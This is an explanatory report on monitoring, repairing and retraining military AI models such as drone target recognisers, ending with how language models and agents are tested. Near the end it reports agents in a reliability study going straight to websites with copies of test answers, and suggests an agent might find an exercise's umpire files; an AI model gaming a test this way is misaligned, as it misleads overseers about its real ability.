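Garg and colleagues use a confidence threshold instead of an average. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 validation pictures right. Engineers find the threshold that the model's confidence falls below on exactly 100 of those pictures, say 70 per cent. If its confidence is below 70 per cent on 250 of the next 1,000 field pictures, its estimated accuracy is 75 per cent. In their tests, this method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods.

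Applying the same confidence correction to every class works badly when some classes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore calibrate each class separately and combine several kinds of confidence score. They tested the method on six tasks with 6,572 test settings, and it reduced the error of the performance estimates by 43 per cent in real-world classification. The method can also estimate precision and recall, which a drone unit needs more than accuracy, because a model that never reports a tank is still 99 per cent accurate if only 10 objects in 1,000 are tanks.

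All these methods assume that confidence and accuracy are related in the field as they were in the validation data. Li and colleagues mainly study changes in how images are taken, such as a different scanner, and the assumption can fail even there. The US Air Force's missile recogniser stayed confident when most of its answers were wrong, so its average confidence would have hidden the failure. An enemy who builds convincing decoys is trying to cause such confident mistakes.

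### Flagging single unfamiliar pictures

An operator also needs to know which pictures the model may have classified wrongly. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual shifts from anomalies, which are single inputs far outside the training data. A model can give a confident wrong answer on an anomaly even while it works well on everything else.

Software for detecting unfamiliar inputs gives each picture a score. One common score measures how far the picture's features lie from those of the training pictures, in units of their normal spread. With two independent features, it is

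d² = ((f₁ − m₁) ÷ s₁)² + ((f₂ − m₂) ÷ s₂)²

where f is the picture's value for a feature, m is the average in training and s is the standard deviation. If a picture is four standard deviations from the average on one feature and one on the other, d² is 17. For bell-shaped data, 99 per cent of familiar pictures score below about 9.2, so the software would send this one to an analyst.

The method assumes that the model's mistakes have unusual features. A tractor whose features fall among those of the tanks will get the label "tank" and pass as familiar. Detection also depends on how the inputs have changed. Nguyen and colleagues tested a refined version of this score, distance from the training data, on batches of images, and it caught 89 per cent of the changes in tissue images and 4 per cent of those in the photographs. Engineers can use familiar pictures to set the false-alarm rate in advance,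 but they cannot set the share of bad inputs the detector will catch, because that depends on which bad inputs arrive.

### Seven false alarms a month

If the software runs a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate every hour for 30 days, it makes 720 checks and raises about seven false alarms, even if nothing has changed. A unit with 20 drones, each with its own detector, would get about 144. If one drone's model fails once a month and the detector catches it, only about one in eight of that drone's alarms is genuine.

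The unit could lower the limit until the chance of any false alarm in a month is about 5 per cent, but each of the month's 720 checks would then need a false-alarm rate of 0.05 ÷ 720, or about 0.007 per cent, and would miss many real failures. Sequential tests work better because they add up evidence over time and allow checking after every new picture.

Many tests for detecting a rise in a model's error rate work like a series of bets. Suppose a model is normally wrong 10 per cent of the time and analysts check randomly chosen labels one by one. The test starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 3 for each wrong label and by 7/9 for each right one. While the error rate stays at 10 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 per cent, however often anyone looks. If the error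 rate rises to 30 per cent, the score typically grows by about 17 per cent per check and reaches 100 after about 30 checks.

This simple test is weak after a long good period, which drives the score down. After 50 ordinary checks the score is typically about 0.003, and if the model then starts failing, the alarm takes about 68 more checks to trigger. Other versions avoid this by starting a new bet at every check and adding up the scores. Their guarantee is weaker because it only sets a minimum average time between false alarms.

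Prinster and colleagues' test is of this kind. On the medical data, it detected a harmful change after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for an older sequential test with the same 1 per cent limit on false alarms. On two other data sets, the delays were 190 cases against 603, and 173 against 803. The newer test also adapts to mild changes in the inputs, so it raised no alarm when the patient mix changed harmlessly. But it needs the correct answer soon after each prediction, which a hospital or a bicycle-hire company can supply more easily than a drone unit.

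Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, apply the betting idea to text and images that come without correct answers. Their monitor bets on a guess about what has changed, which it keeps revising. In one version, a language model generates simple questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. When the share of reviews mentioning it rose from 52 to 88 per cent, this version detected the change sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. A reference sample of 30 examples was enough to control false alarms, provided the examples were independent.

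Zhou and colleagues also tried it on software that drafts doctors' notes at a San Francisco hospital. The monitors detected an update by the supplier, but many of the doctors thought it had improved the notes. Even a very good detector of change can therefore raise an alarm about an improvement, so somebody still has to look at the cases.

### Checking a small random sample

The most dependable way to measure a model's current accuracy is to have analysts check a random sample of its recent outputs. This works for every kind of shift, including concept shift, if the analysts can find out the correct answers. For the white vans, they would need more than the picture the model classified, such as a report from someone who saw the troops get out.

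If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a random sample of 100 labels is enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 6 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating it to within 2 points takes about 860 labels. A unit can therefore detect a large drop in accuracy with few labels, but needs many more to detect a small one.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small sample further with a second model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

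error rate = apparent errors on unchecked pictures + (true errors − apparent errors) on checked pictures

where an "apparent error" is a disagreement with the second model and each term is a share of the pictures. Suppose the second model disagrees with the drone's labels on 8 per cent of the unchecked pictures. On 100 checked pictures it disagrees with 9 labels, but analysts find that 14 are wrong. The estimate is 8 + (14 − 9), or 13 per cent. The checked pictures correct for the second model's mistakes, so it doesn't have to be very accurate.

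They tested this on photographs that became steadily noisier, with one checked and 15 unchecked pictures at each step. The error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600, but their monitor did not raise an alarm until about step 760. A monitor using only the checked pictures raised one at about step 800, and one using only the unchecked pictures never did. The second model therefore saved about 40 steps, but in this test a monitor needed some checked pictures to raise an alarm at all. The monitors were allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would mean a longer delay.

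These monitors also average errors since the start of deployment, so they are slow to detect a late collapse in accuracy. If a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time for 1,000 steps and then 40 per cent of the time, the average takes another 200 steps to reach 15 per cent. A unit that expects sudden changes should use a test that gives more weight to recent results.

The sample has to be random, which is difficult because soldiers mostly learn the truth about the places they go to or attack. Suppose the model reports 200 tanks, of which 120 are real. Operators act on the 80 most convincing reports, and 76 of those are correct. A unit that checks only these will put the model's precision at 95 per cent, when it is really 60. It will also learn nothing about the tanks that the model missed, because they produced no reports to act on.

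The unit can still use the operators' results. It can check all 80 reports they acted on and a random 12 of the 120 they ignored, then count each of those 12 ten times. If 76 of the 80 and four of the 12 are real tanks, the estimate is (76 + 40) ÷ 200, or 58 per cent, which is close to the truth. To estimate missed tanks, analysts also have to search some randomly chosen pictures where the model found nothing.

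### What should happen after an alarm

An alarm is of little use if nobody knows how to respond to it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) finds that several recent detection methods do not connect their alarms to a response procedure. Retraining takes time, so a unit needs a fallback it can use at once.

The mildest fallback is abstention, in which the system withholds a label it is unsure of. According to *Suitability Filter* (2025), the first such methods for neural networks relied on the model's confidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and 70 of those are among the 200 with the lowest confidence. If the system withholds these 200, accuracy rises from 90 per cent on the full set to about 96 per cent on the remaining 800. But abstention fails when the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, and the Air Force's recogniser would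 have withheld very few labels.

Somebody also has to deal with the 200 withheld cases. Handing them to an operator works only if the operator has time and can see what the problem is. If each of ten drones sends one operator three cases an hour and each case takes two minutes, the operator is busy for the whole hour. Fog affects all ten drones at once, so the number of cases may double when they are hardest to judge.

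Engineers can use runtime assurance on vehicles that steer themselves. A simple monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to break a safety rule and, if so, switches control from the model to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. The switch has to come early enough for the simpler controller to prevent the violation. Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4), or 50 metres, to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must detect the danger at least 60 metres before the boundary.

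This lets a unit use a model that nobody has verified, but it works only for rules that simple software can check. Such software can check the distance to a boundary if the position data are right, but checking that the model hasn't labelled an ambulance as a troop carrier would require another recogniser with weaknesses of its own.

A fallback can be dangerous. A boat that stops can become an obstacle, as in the US Navy test off California where a second drone boat ran into one that had stalled. A drone that lands when it loses its link may land among enemy troops, and one that flies home by satellite navigation may go the wrong way if the signal is false. An enemy who learns what triggers a fallback can also trigger it, for example by jamming drones so that they all turn back, without having to shoot any down. The right fallback therefore depends on the place and the mission, and testers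 should try it in the conditions that are likely to set it off.

### When operators trust a model too much or too little

Many plans rely on the operator as the last safeguard. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes two ways this fails, both known as automation bias. People trust what an automated system reports, and they overlook problems it has not flagged. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence on Minab made the second mistake.

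A near miss in spring 2026 illustrates the first. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report circulated during the Iran war that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report, which an analyst had produced using AI, was entirely false. Keating adds that US forces were preparing to board the ship and had aircraft in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. It isn't known exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light, so it's unclear whether better checking by the analyst would have been enough.

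Keating also cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members in Gaza, although it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, a person who approves 1,000 names without checking approves about 100 wrong ones. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said more generally that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI.

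Operators are sometimes right to distrust a warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. But an operator who distrusts every warning will also reject the true ones. These cases don't show how often people accept false warnings or reject true ones, because the accounts don't include the false warnings that people caught or the true ones they ignored.

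A unit can measure both in an exercise with recorded flights. Suppose operators review 1,000 boxes, of which the organisers know that 100 are wrong. The results of three imaginary operators might look like this:

| Operator | Wrong boxes accepted (of 100) | Right boxes rejected (of 900) | Share of accepted boxes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts almost everything | 90 | 5 | 9% |
| Rejects anything doubtful | 10 | 300 | 2% |
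| Checks the doubtful boxes | 30 | 40 | 3% |

The third operator makes the fewest mistakes in total. The second may still be the best choice for approving strikes, where accepting a wrong box can kill civilians, but would be a poor choice for a search that must not miss a vehicle.

The same exercise can test remedies, such as displaying the model's confidence or giving operators a training course. Organisers can apply the remedy to a random half of the operators and compare both kinds of mistake between the two halves. When they test a confidence display, the flights should include conditions in which the model is overconfident, since a display that helps in summer may lead operators to accept wrong boxes in snow. Wrong boxes should also be about as rare as in real use, because operators who find a mistake in every tenth box are likely to stay more alert than those who find one in a thousand.

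Everyday records are harder to interpret than such an exercise. At the hospital in San Francisco, doctors made fewer edits of certain kinds to the drafted notes after the software update. Their comments suggest that the drafts had improved, but Zhou and colleagues list automation bias among the possible causes of such changes. If a drone unit's operators start rejecting fewer of the model's boxes, the model may be improving or the operators may have stopped checking them, and the only way to know which is to compare the boxes with the correct answers.

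## How are fielded models repaired and updated?

When checks show that a model is failing, somebody has to build a better version and get it onto every drone. MLOps (machine learning operations) is the engineering practice of versioning, testing, deploying, monitoring and updating models, so that an update is a routine job rather than a new development project. In *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), Cruickshank and Kohtz, two US Army officers, expect a model that detects objects from the ground to need retraining at least every time the terrain changes, for example from countryside to city. For some units, that could mean several updates in one operation.

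### One update, step by step

Suppose a unit has 20 reconnaissance drones, and their model labels only 45 per cent of vehicles correctly in snow. The unit first has to collect pictures of vehicles in snow. If each drone makes three two-hour flights a day and records video at 5 megabits a second, the unit gathers 270 gigabytes a day. Sending all of it over a link of 10 megabits a second would take 60 hours, so the unit has to select pictures on the drones or carry the storage drives back by hand. Each drone should also save some random frames, so the collection includes vehicles the model missed.

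Analysts then select and label pictures. Hundreds of nearly identical frames of one truck add little, while pictures on which the model had low confidence are often more useful. Labelling by hand is slow, and it is quicker to accept the old model's output as ground truth. But if the old model labelled 400 of 1,000 snow-covered trucks as tractors, those 400 pictures will train the new model to make the same mistake. Keeping only the confident labels does not solve the problem, because models can be confidently wrong. People should at least label the test pictures by hand, without seeing the model's labels, or the test won't reveal the mistake either.

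The developers next retrain the model, usually starting from the existing weights because this takes fewer pictures and less computing than starting over. Training reduces errors only on the pictures used, so if these all show snow, it may change weights that the model needs for summer fields. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually prevent it by mixing old pictures with the new ones, which requires that the old pictures were kept.

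Testers therefore have to check the new model on the old conditions as well as the new one. The results might look like this:

| Test pictures | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 in snow | 45% | 80% |
| 500 of summer fields | 95% | 86% |
| All 1,000 | 70% | 83% |

The average has risen by 13 points, but in July the new model would make almost three times as many mistakes as the old one. The unit could keep both models and switch between them by season, but someone would have to decide which to use during a thaw. It is safer to decide before retraining how much accuracy the model may lose in each condition, and to test enough separate vehicles to detect a loss of that size.

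An official then has to approve the new version. Putting every small change through the full approval process may delay a repair until the conditions it was made for have passed, but treating new weights as a routine software patch may put an untested model in soldiers' hands. Officials can save time by agreeing in advance which changes need which tests. Retraining on more pictures of a familiar truck might need only a standard test, while a new camera would need a much larger one.

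The last test before deployment should use the compressed version of the model on the drone's own computer. Some drones will be away or out of contact when the update goes out. If 12 of the 20 receive it, those 12 label 80 per cent of vehicles correctly in snow, while the other eight still label only 45 per cent correctly. The fleet's average of 66 per cent then understates the improvement from the update. Two drones may also give the same truck different labels. Each label should therefore carry the version number of the model that produced it.

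The unit can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on two drones first and comparing their results with those of the others over the same ground. If the new version does worse, the unit rolls back to the previous one. It also has to restore the matching software and confidence thresholds, because a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. The old model still fails in snow, so operators need a fallback until the next update.

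### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO is a public example of a military programme built to speed up this cycle. The Navy hunts for mines with unmanned underwater vehicles, whose onboard models pick out possible mines in sonar and camera images. A model trained in one sea may do badly in another, where the seabed and mines are different.

The project began in 2022. Edwards reports in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers* that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, signed agreements that autumn with five companies: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases. These companies built tools for modifying, tracking and redeploying models, while other organisations, including Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, developed the models.

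The main test came in autumn 2023 at a Navy exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. The Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats, and sent them back to the operators. The tools cut update time by 97 per cent. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives the change as six months to a few days, which is consistent with that figure. After the exercise, all five companies' tools moved towards production.

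In 2025 Domino won a further 16.5 million dollars to continue the work with the other four companies. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reports that the project was also expanding beyond mines. In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to 99.7 million dollars. By then the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, according to *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), a Reuters report. The software also lets the Navy monitor how models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. This is the supplier's estimate for a hypothetical move, and a Navy spokesman did not immediately comment.

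Domino's figures also differ from those for the exercise. *Mean time to effect* (2026), a company blog post, reports that retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment time from 6 months to 6 days, but does not explain whether the two stages overlap. It says software updates had to wait for the vehicles' hardware maintenance until the project separated the two, which plausibly explains the old delays. The figure of six months to a few days is the better one to use because it describes a particular Navy exercise.

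Faster updates help only if the new models are better than the ones they replace. Verdict, a business news site, quotes a Navy commander, Shaun Lieb, who credits the project with improving the Navy's "ability to detect targets of interest". To check this, the Navy would need to compare the share of mines found and the number of false alarms before and after an update, ideally over the same dummy mines on the same seabed. Edwards, Stone and Domino report times and contract values but no detection rates, so the case for the project rests on speed.

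The Navy is trying the same idea on submarines. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) reports that the Navy and Lockheed Martin demonstrated a sonar system that can be retrained quickly that summer at RIMPAC, a multinational naval exercise.

### How much time a faster update saves

The formula for the availability of equipment gives a rough idea of the value of speed. If a model stays within its specification for m days on average, and a working replacement takes r days to arrive after it fails, then

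share of time with a valid model = m ÷ (m + r)

If m is 60 days and an update takes 180 days, the unit has a valid model 25 per cent of the time (60 ÷ 240). Cutting the update to six days raises that to 91 per cent (60 ÷ 66).

This assumes that the unit notices the failure at once, that every update works, and that each new model also lasts 60 days on average. It also assumes a model is either valid or useless, although accuracy often declines gradually. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

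| Assumption | 180-day update | 6-day update |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 91% |
| The unit takes 30 days to notice a failure | 22% | 63% |
| Only half of the updates work | 14% | 83% |
| Models last 10 days instead of 60 | 5% | 63% |

A month's delay in noticing a failure matters little when updates are slow, but it accounts for most of the lost time when an update takes six days. Halving the update time to three days would raise the share only from 63 to 65 per cent, whereas noticing failures within ten days would raise it to 79. A navy that has cut its update time to a few days should therefore spend any additional money on checking the models in use.

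The 25 per cent figure is probably too high. A model that takes 180 days to build relies on data that may be 180 days old. If conditions change at random, once every 60 days on average, the chance of another change during the update is 1 − e^(−180/60), or 95 per cent, so most models from the slow process would be out of date when fielded. For a six-day update, the chance is about 10 per cent.

### Schedules, triggers and forecasts

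A unit also has to decide when to start an update. It can retrain on a fixed schedule, wait for a trigger such as a drift alarm or a rise in errors, or use software that forecasts whether retraining will be worth the resources it uses.

Dasari (2026) compared retraining schedules and triggers in *When to Retrain*, using 3,933 simulated runs. In the main set, a simple model classified a stream of 10,000 artificial cases, and the rule for the correct answer changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new version took effect only after a delay. The table gives the average accuracy after the change for models whose weights stayed fixed between retrainings.

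| When the model was retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors passed a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a drift detector raised an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining worked better than triggered retraining for sudden and gradual changes, the two cases in which a trigger might seem most useful. The error limit triggered at least two-thirds of its retrainings in response to random fluctuations, before anything had changed. The drift detector retrained too rarely during gradual changes, using only 30 per cent of its allowed retrainings, because it was designed to detect a sharp rise in errors. Triggers did better when conditions switched back and forth, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

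These results depend on the tight limit on retraining, because each false alarm wastes one of the few retrainings allowed. A unit that could retrain as often as it liked would lose less by using a trigger. But the simulated triggers received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. A drone unit seldom gets it that soon, so its triggers would probably work less well than Dasari's.

A schedule can also fail if updates take too long. Dasari did not allow a new retraining to start while another was in progress. When retrainings were scheduled every 500 steps but each took 520, the software skipped every second one and ran only about 10 of the 20 budgeted. A unit that plans a new model every five days but needs six to produce it would have the same problem, unless two teams worked in parallel.

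Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the decision as a matter of cost:

total cost = cost of wrong answers + number of retrainings × cost of each

Suppose the drones label 1,000 vehicles a month and each wrong label costs one unit. The old model is forecast to mislabel 20, 25 and 30 per cent of vehicles over the next three months, or 750 in total. A new model is forecast to mislabel 10, 15 and 20 per cent, or 450. Retraining is worthwhile if it costs less than 300 units, including computing, testing and approval. Regol and colleagues' software learns to forecast these error rates from the records of earlier models, and allows for uncertainty in the forecasts.

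The method had the lowest total cost on six of seven data sets and came a close second on the other. On a set of wildlife-camera photographs, which resemble reconnaissance pictures more than the other sets do, its cost score was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for the best rival and 2.50 for a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future. The method needs a history of several models tested on later data, which a new military programme will not have. It also assumes that future losses of accuracy will follow past patterns, which may not hold if an enemy introduces a new decoy.

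Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, report that another learned policy cut the computing time spent on updates by 88 per cent compared with a fixed schedule, on a task of predicting flight delays. But the model was barely better than guessing under either policy, so the saving is weak evidence for the learned one. Balanced accuracy, which gives delayed and punctual flights equal weight, was about 51 per cent under both, and guessing would score 50.

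For a drone unit, a schedule is therefore the better starting point. The unit should also test the model immediately, and retrain it if necessary, whenever it knows that something important has changed. It doesn't need a drift detector to notice changes it made itself, such as fitting a new camera or moving to another theatre.

### Learning on the device

The most accurate models in Dasari's main simulations adjusted their weights slightly after every case. They averaged about 77 per cent accuracy after the change under every retraining policy, even with no full retraining, while models with fixed weights averaged 66 per cent under the best policy. This is a strong argument for letting a drone learn as it flies, especially where it has no network and the enemy adapts quickly.

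However, the simulated models learned from correct answers that they received immediately. A drone that labels a truck as a tractor usually gets no correction, and if it learns from its own label, it will become more confident in the mistake.

Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Skylark Labs, the company behind the system, try to avoid this in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* by having robots learn only from successes. The robots keep the main model fixed after it leaves the laboratory and store new experience in a separate memory. When a robot completes a familiar task under slightly different conditions, such as grasping an object that is further away, the software checks that the action worked and saves a record. The robot can later adapt that record to similar scenes without retraining or an operator's label.

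This raised the success rate on varied tasks from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent. In a simulated series of tasks, performance on the earlier ones fell by only 0.5 points, compared with 11.4 for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. The separate memory seems to prevent most catastrophic forgetting. But the system was not designed to learn from its failures or to handle completely new kinds of task. It also needs a way to tell success from failure. A robot can often check whether it is holding an object, but a drone that has identified a tank cannot use the same picture to confirm that it was right.

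Testing is the larger obstacle, because test results apply to only one version of a model. If 20 drones each learn from their own flights, after a week the unit has 20 different models, none of them tested. Showing 95 per cent reliability for each would take 59 failure-free flights per drone, or 1,180 in all, and the models would have to stop learning during the tests. An enemy could also plant decoys to teach the drones the wrong lesson. Keeping the main model fixed and storing new lessons as separate records reduces the problem, because engineers can inspect or delete the records, but each new record can still change what the robot does.

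One compromise is to let the drones collect examples and suggest changes, but to install a change only after it has passed a common test at base. Another is to let each drone adjust something narrow, such as its brightness correction, within a range that testers have already checked. Learning on the device makes most sense for a vehicle that spends months out of contact. If a new target recogniser can arrive from base in six days, letting each weapon change its own saves less than a week, and most of the test evidence would no longer apply.

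### Sustainment plans and data rights

Somebody also has to do all this work for as long as the system is in service. A sustainment plan sets out who will maintain it, how often and at what cost. Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024), in *Planning for AI Sustainment*, drew one up for an imaginary target-recognition system on the vehicles of an armoured brigade, with one detection model. These are their estimates of the hours of work for each event:

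| Task | Brigade exercise | Rotation at a training centre |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | 120 | 320 |
| Monitoring the data | 80 | 160 |
| Monitoring the model | 80 | 160 |
| Retraining and reinstalling the model | 32 | 40 |

Retraining takes the least time of any job in both columns, so a faster computer would save little, but better labelling tools could save a great deal. The model also needs an annual renewal and certification, estimated at 180 hours, though this could vary widely. With one rotation and one exercise, the year's total is 1,172 hours, more than half a year's work for one person. A brigade at war that needed the rotation's workload every month would use 8,160 hours a year, about four full-time jobs.

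Cruickshank and Kohtz recommend that soldiers monitor and retrain the model by following a written procedure, and that contractors design the procedure and the tests and replace the model when it becomes obsolete. In their illustrative estimate for nine brigades over 20 years, using only contractors would cost about $30.2 million, and the mixed plan would save about $11.6 million. The saving depends on counting soldiers' time at their hourly salary plus four or five dollars for training, which leaves out the other duties a captain could be doing instead of retraining a model. The stronger argument for using soldiers is that they are already in the field when the terrain changes.

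A unit whose contract provides the finished weights but no training pictures, labels or training code can run the model but cannot properly retrain it. US contracts distinguish several levels of data rights. Under limited rights, mostly only the government itself can use a company's technical data, while government purpose rights also let it pass the data to another contractor for government work. Cruickshank and Kohtz advise programmes to obtain at least government purpose rights so they can change their maintenance arrangements later. They cite a RAND study which found that programme offices often did not understand data rights, and that the government tended to give in to companies' ownership claims to avoid going to court.

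An army can avoid some of these disputes by writing the surrounding software itself. Three Army captains, Fairfield, Hyde and McCormick, argue in *Commoditizing AI/ML Models* (2024) that if the Army owned this code, it could buy individual models like spare parts and replace one supplier's model with another's. The Army would still need the right to use each model's training data, or it would have to go back to the supplier for every update.

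### What US acquisition policy requires

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, checked whether US rules guide programme offices in planning for any of this. They followed an imaginary targeting system through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, and compared it with an ordinary flight-planning program. They rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. It was explicit only on testing, and partial on data rights and quality, security and traceability, human oversight, and maintenance after fielding.

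The guidance supports continued monitoring, performance standards for new versions, and rollback plans. But it sets no standard for detecting drift and no clear triggers for retraining a model or reauthorising it after a major change. Lugo and Davis warn that an office may therefore treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the tests it needs. The guidance also does not clearly require a record linking each fielded version to its training data, settings, weights and software. Without one, investigators may be unable to tell whether bad data or bad code caused an error, and a unit may not know which version is safe to restore.

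One person did all the rating, and the programme was imaginary, so the study shows gaps in the documents, not how real offices behave. Its list of documents also omits Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, which requires programme managers to state in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. The gap in retesting rules may therefore be smaller than the study suggests, although the manual leaves the choice of triggers to each programme.

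An office can add the missing terms to its own contract. For the drones, it might require retraining when checked accuracy falls below 85 per cent in any listed condition, a full retest after any change of sensor, and the ability to restore the previous version within an hour. But Lugo and Davis point out that the office has to know enough to ask for such terms itself when the standard guidance does not include them.

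## Can language models and AI agents be assessed in the same way?

Language models and AI agents can be assessed only partly in the same way as the drone's image model. Testers can still run trials and count failures, but the image model is easy to test because it chooses from a short list of labels, gives the same answer whenever it receives the same picture, and keeps its weights until somebody retrains it. A language model that drafts plans has no such list, may answer the same request differently twice, and may have a new version next month. An agent also has tools and a memory, so the system can change within a week of testing even if nobody updates it.

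### Scoring answers without a list of labels

Suppose a staff officer asks a language model to summarise the supply situation of three brigades. Many different summaries would be acceptable, so testers cannot compare the output with one stored answer. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) advises military testers to define success separately for each task. Some questions have one correct answer, some should be answered with "I don't know", and others need a panel of experts to judge whether the response is good enough.

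O'Brien focuses on a common design in which the model must base its answers on a set collection of documents. For a language model, users' habits and the state of the documents are operating conditions, much as snow and fog are for the drone. Testers should ask some questions that the documents can't answer, to see how often the model makes something up. Other questions should contain a false assumption, because training tends to make models agree with the user. If an officer asks when the second brigade crossed the river, and no brigade has crossed it, the system should correct the officer. Testers can also add obsolete or contradictory documents, put typing errors into the questions, and follow a correct answer with "Are you sure?" to see whether the model abandons it.

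Public tests give a rough idea of how often current models get facts wrong. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs one that rewards correct answers, penalises false ones and does not penalise refusals. In late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, a measure of invented answers, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B was next, at 8 per cent. Its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion weights, so its low rate probably comes from declining many questions rather than answering them correctly. An intelligence analyst might prefer a model that often declines to one that gives more correct answers but also invents more. These scores help with choosing a model, but a headquarters would still have to measure errors on its own documents.

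### The same task, five times

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Turning the randomness off does not make them fully repeatable, because small rounding differences on the supplier's servers can still change the output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much this matters for agents. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ran every task five times. There were 165 general tasks, such as research on the web, and 26 simulated customer-service cases. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score for that task is

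outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if all five runs of a task succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists average scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy. One agent succeeded only 16.7 per cent of the time but still scored 0.80, because it mostly failed the same tasks every time.

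Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task. Most agents still performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced performance more, with agents keeping between 76 and 96 per cent of their normal success rate. This is a practical problem for a headquarters, because two officers will seldom phrase the same request identically.

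Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are newer than the models in this study. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, a more recent test, measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model, from a competitor of Google DeepMind, scored 92.4 per cent, so even the best model is not completely dependable on easy questions.

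Repeated runs of one task, like frames of one video, are not separate evidence that an agent can do a job. Some variation between runs is harmless. O'Brien points out that two different summaries are fine if both are acceptable, but it is a problem if the system switches between acceptable and unacceptable ones.

An agent with network access may also find the answers to its test. The Princeton team found many cases in which agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers, and had to block those sites. In a military exercise, an agent might find the umpires' files in the same way.

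### Twenty steps at 98 per cent

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to turn an order into a transport plan, and every step has to be right. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a correct plan is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. For 100 steps it is 13 per cent. To get all 20 steps right 95 per cent of the time, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.7 per cent of the time.

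Real agents can do better than this because they can notice and correct mistakes. If a check catches and repairs a share c of the errors before the next step, then

chance of a correct plan = (1 − 0.02 × (1 − c))²⁰

With c at 80 per cent, the chance rises from 67 to 92 per cent. But the check must be able to recognise the error. Software can easily detect that a truck is overloaded, but may not detect that the agent chose the wrong bridge.

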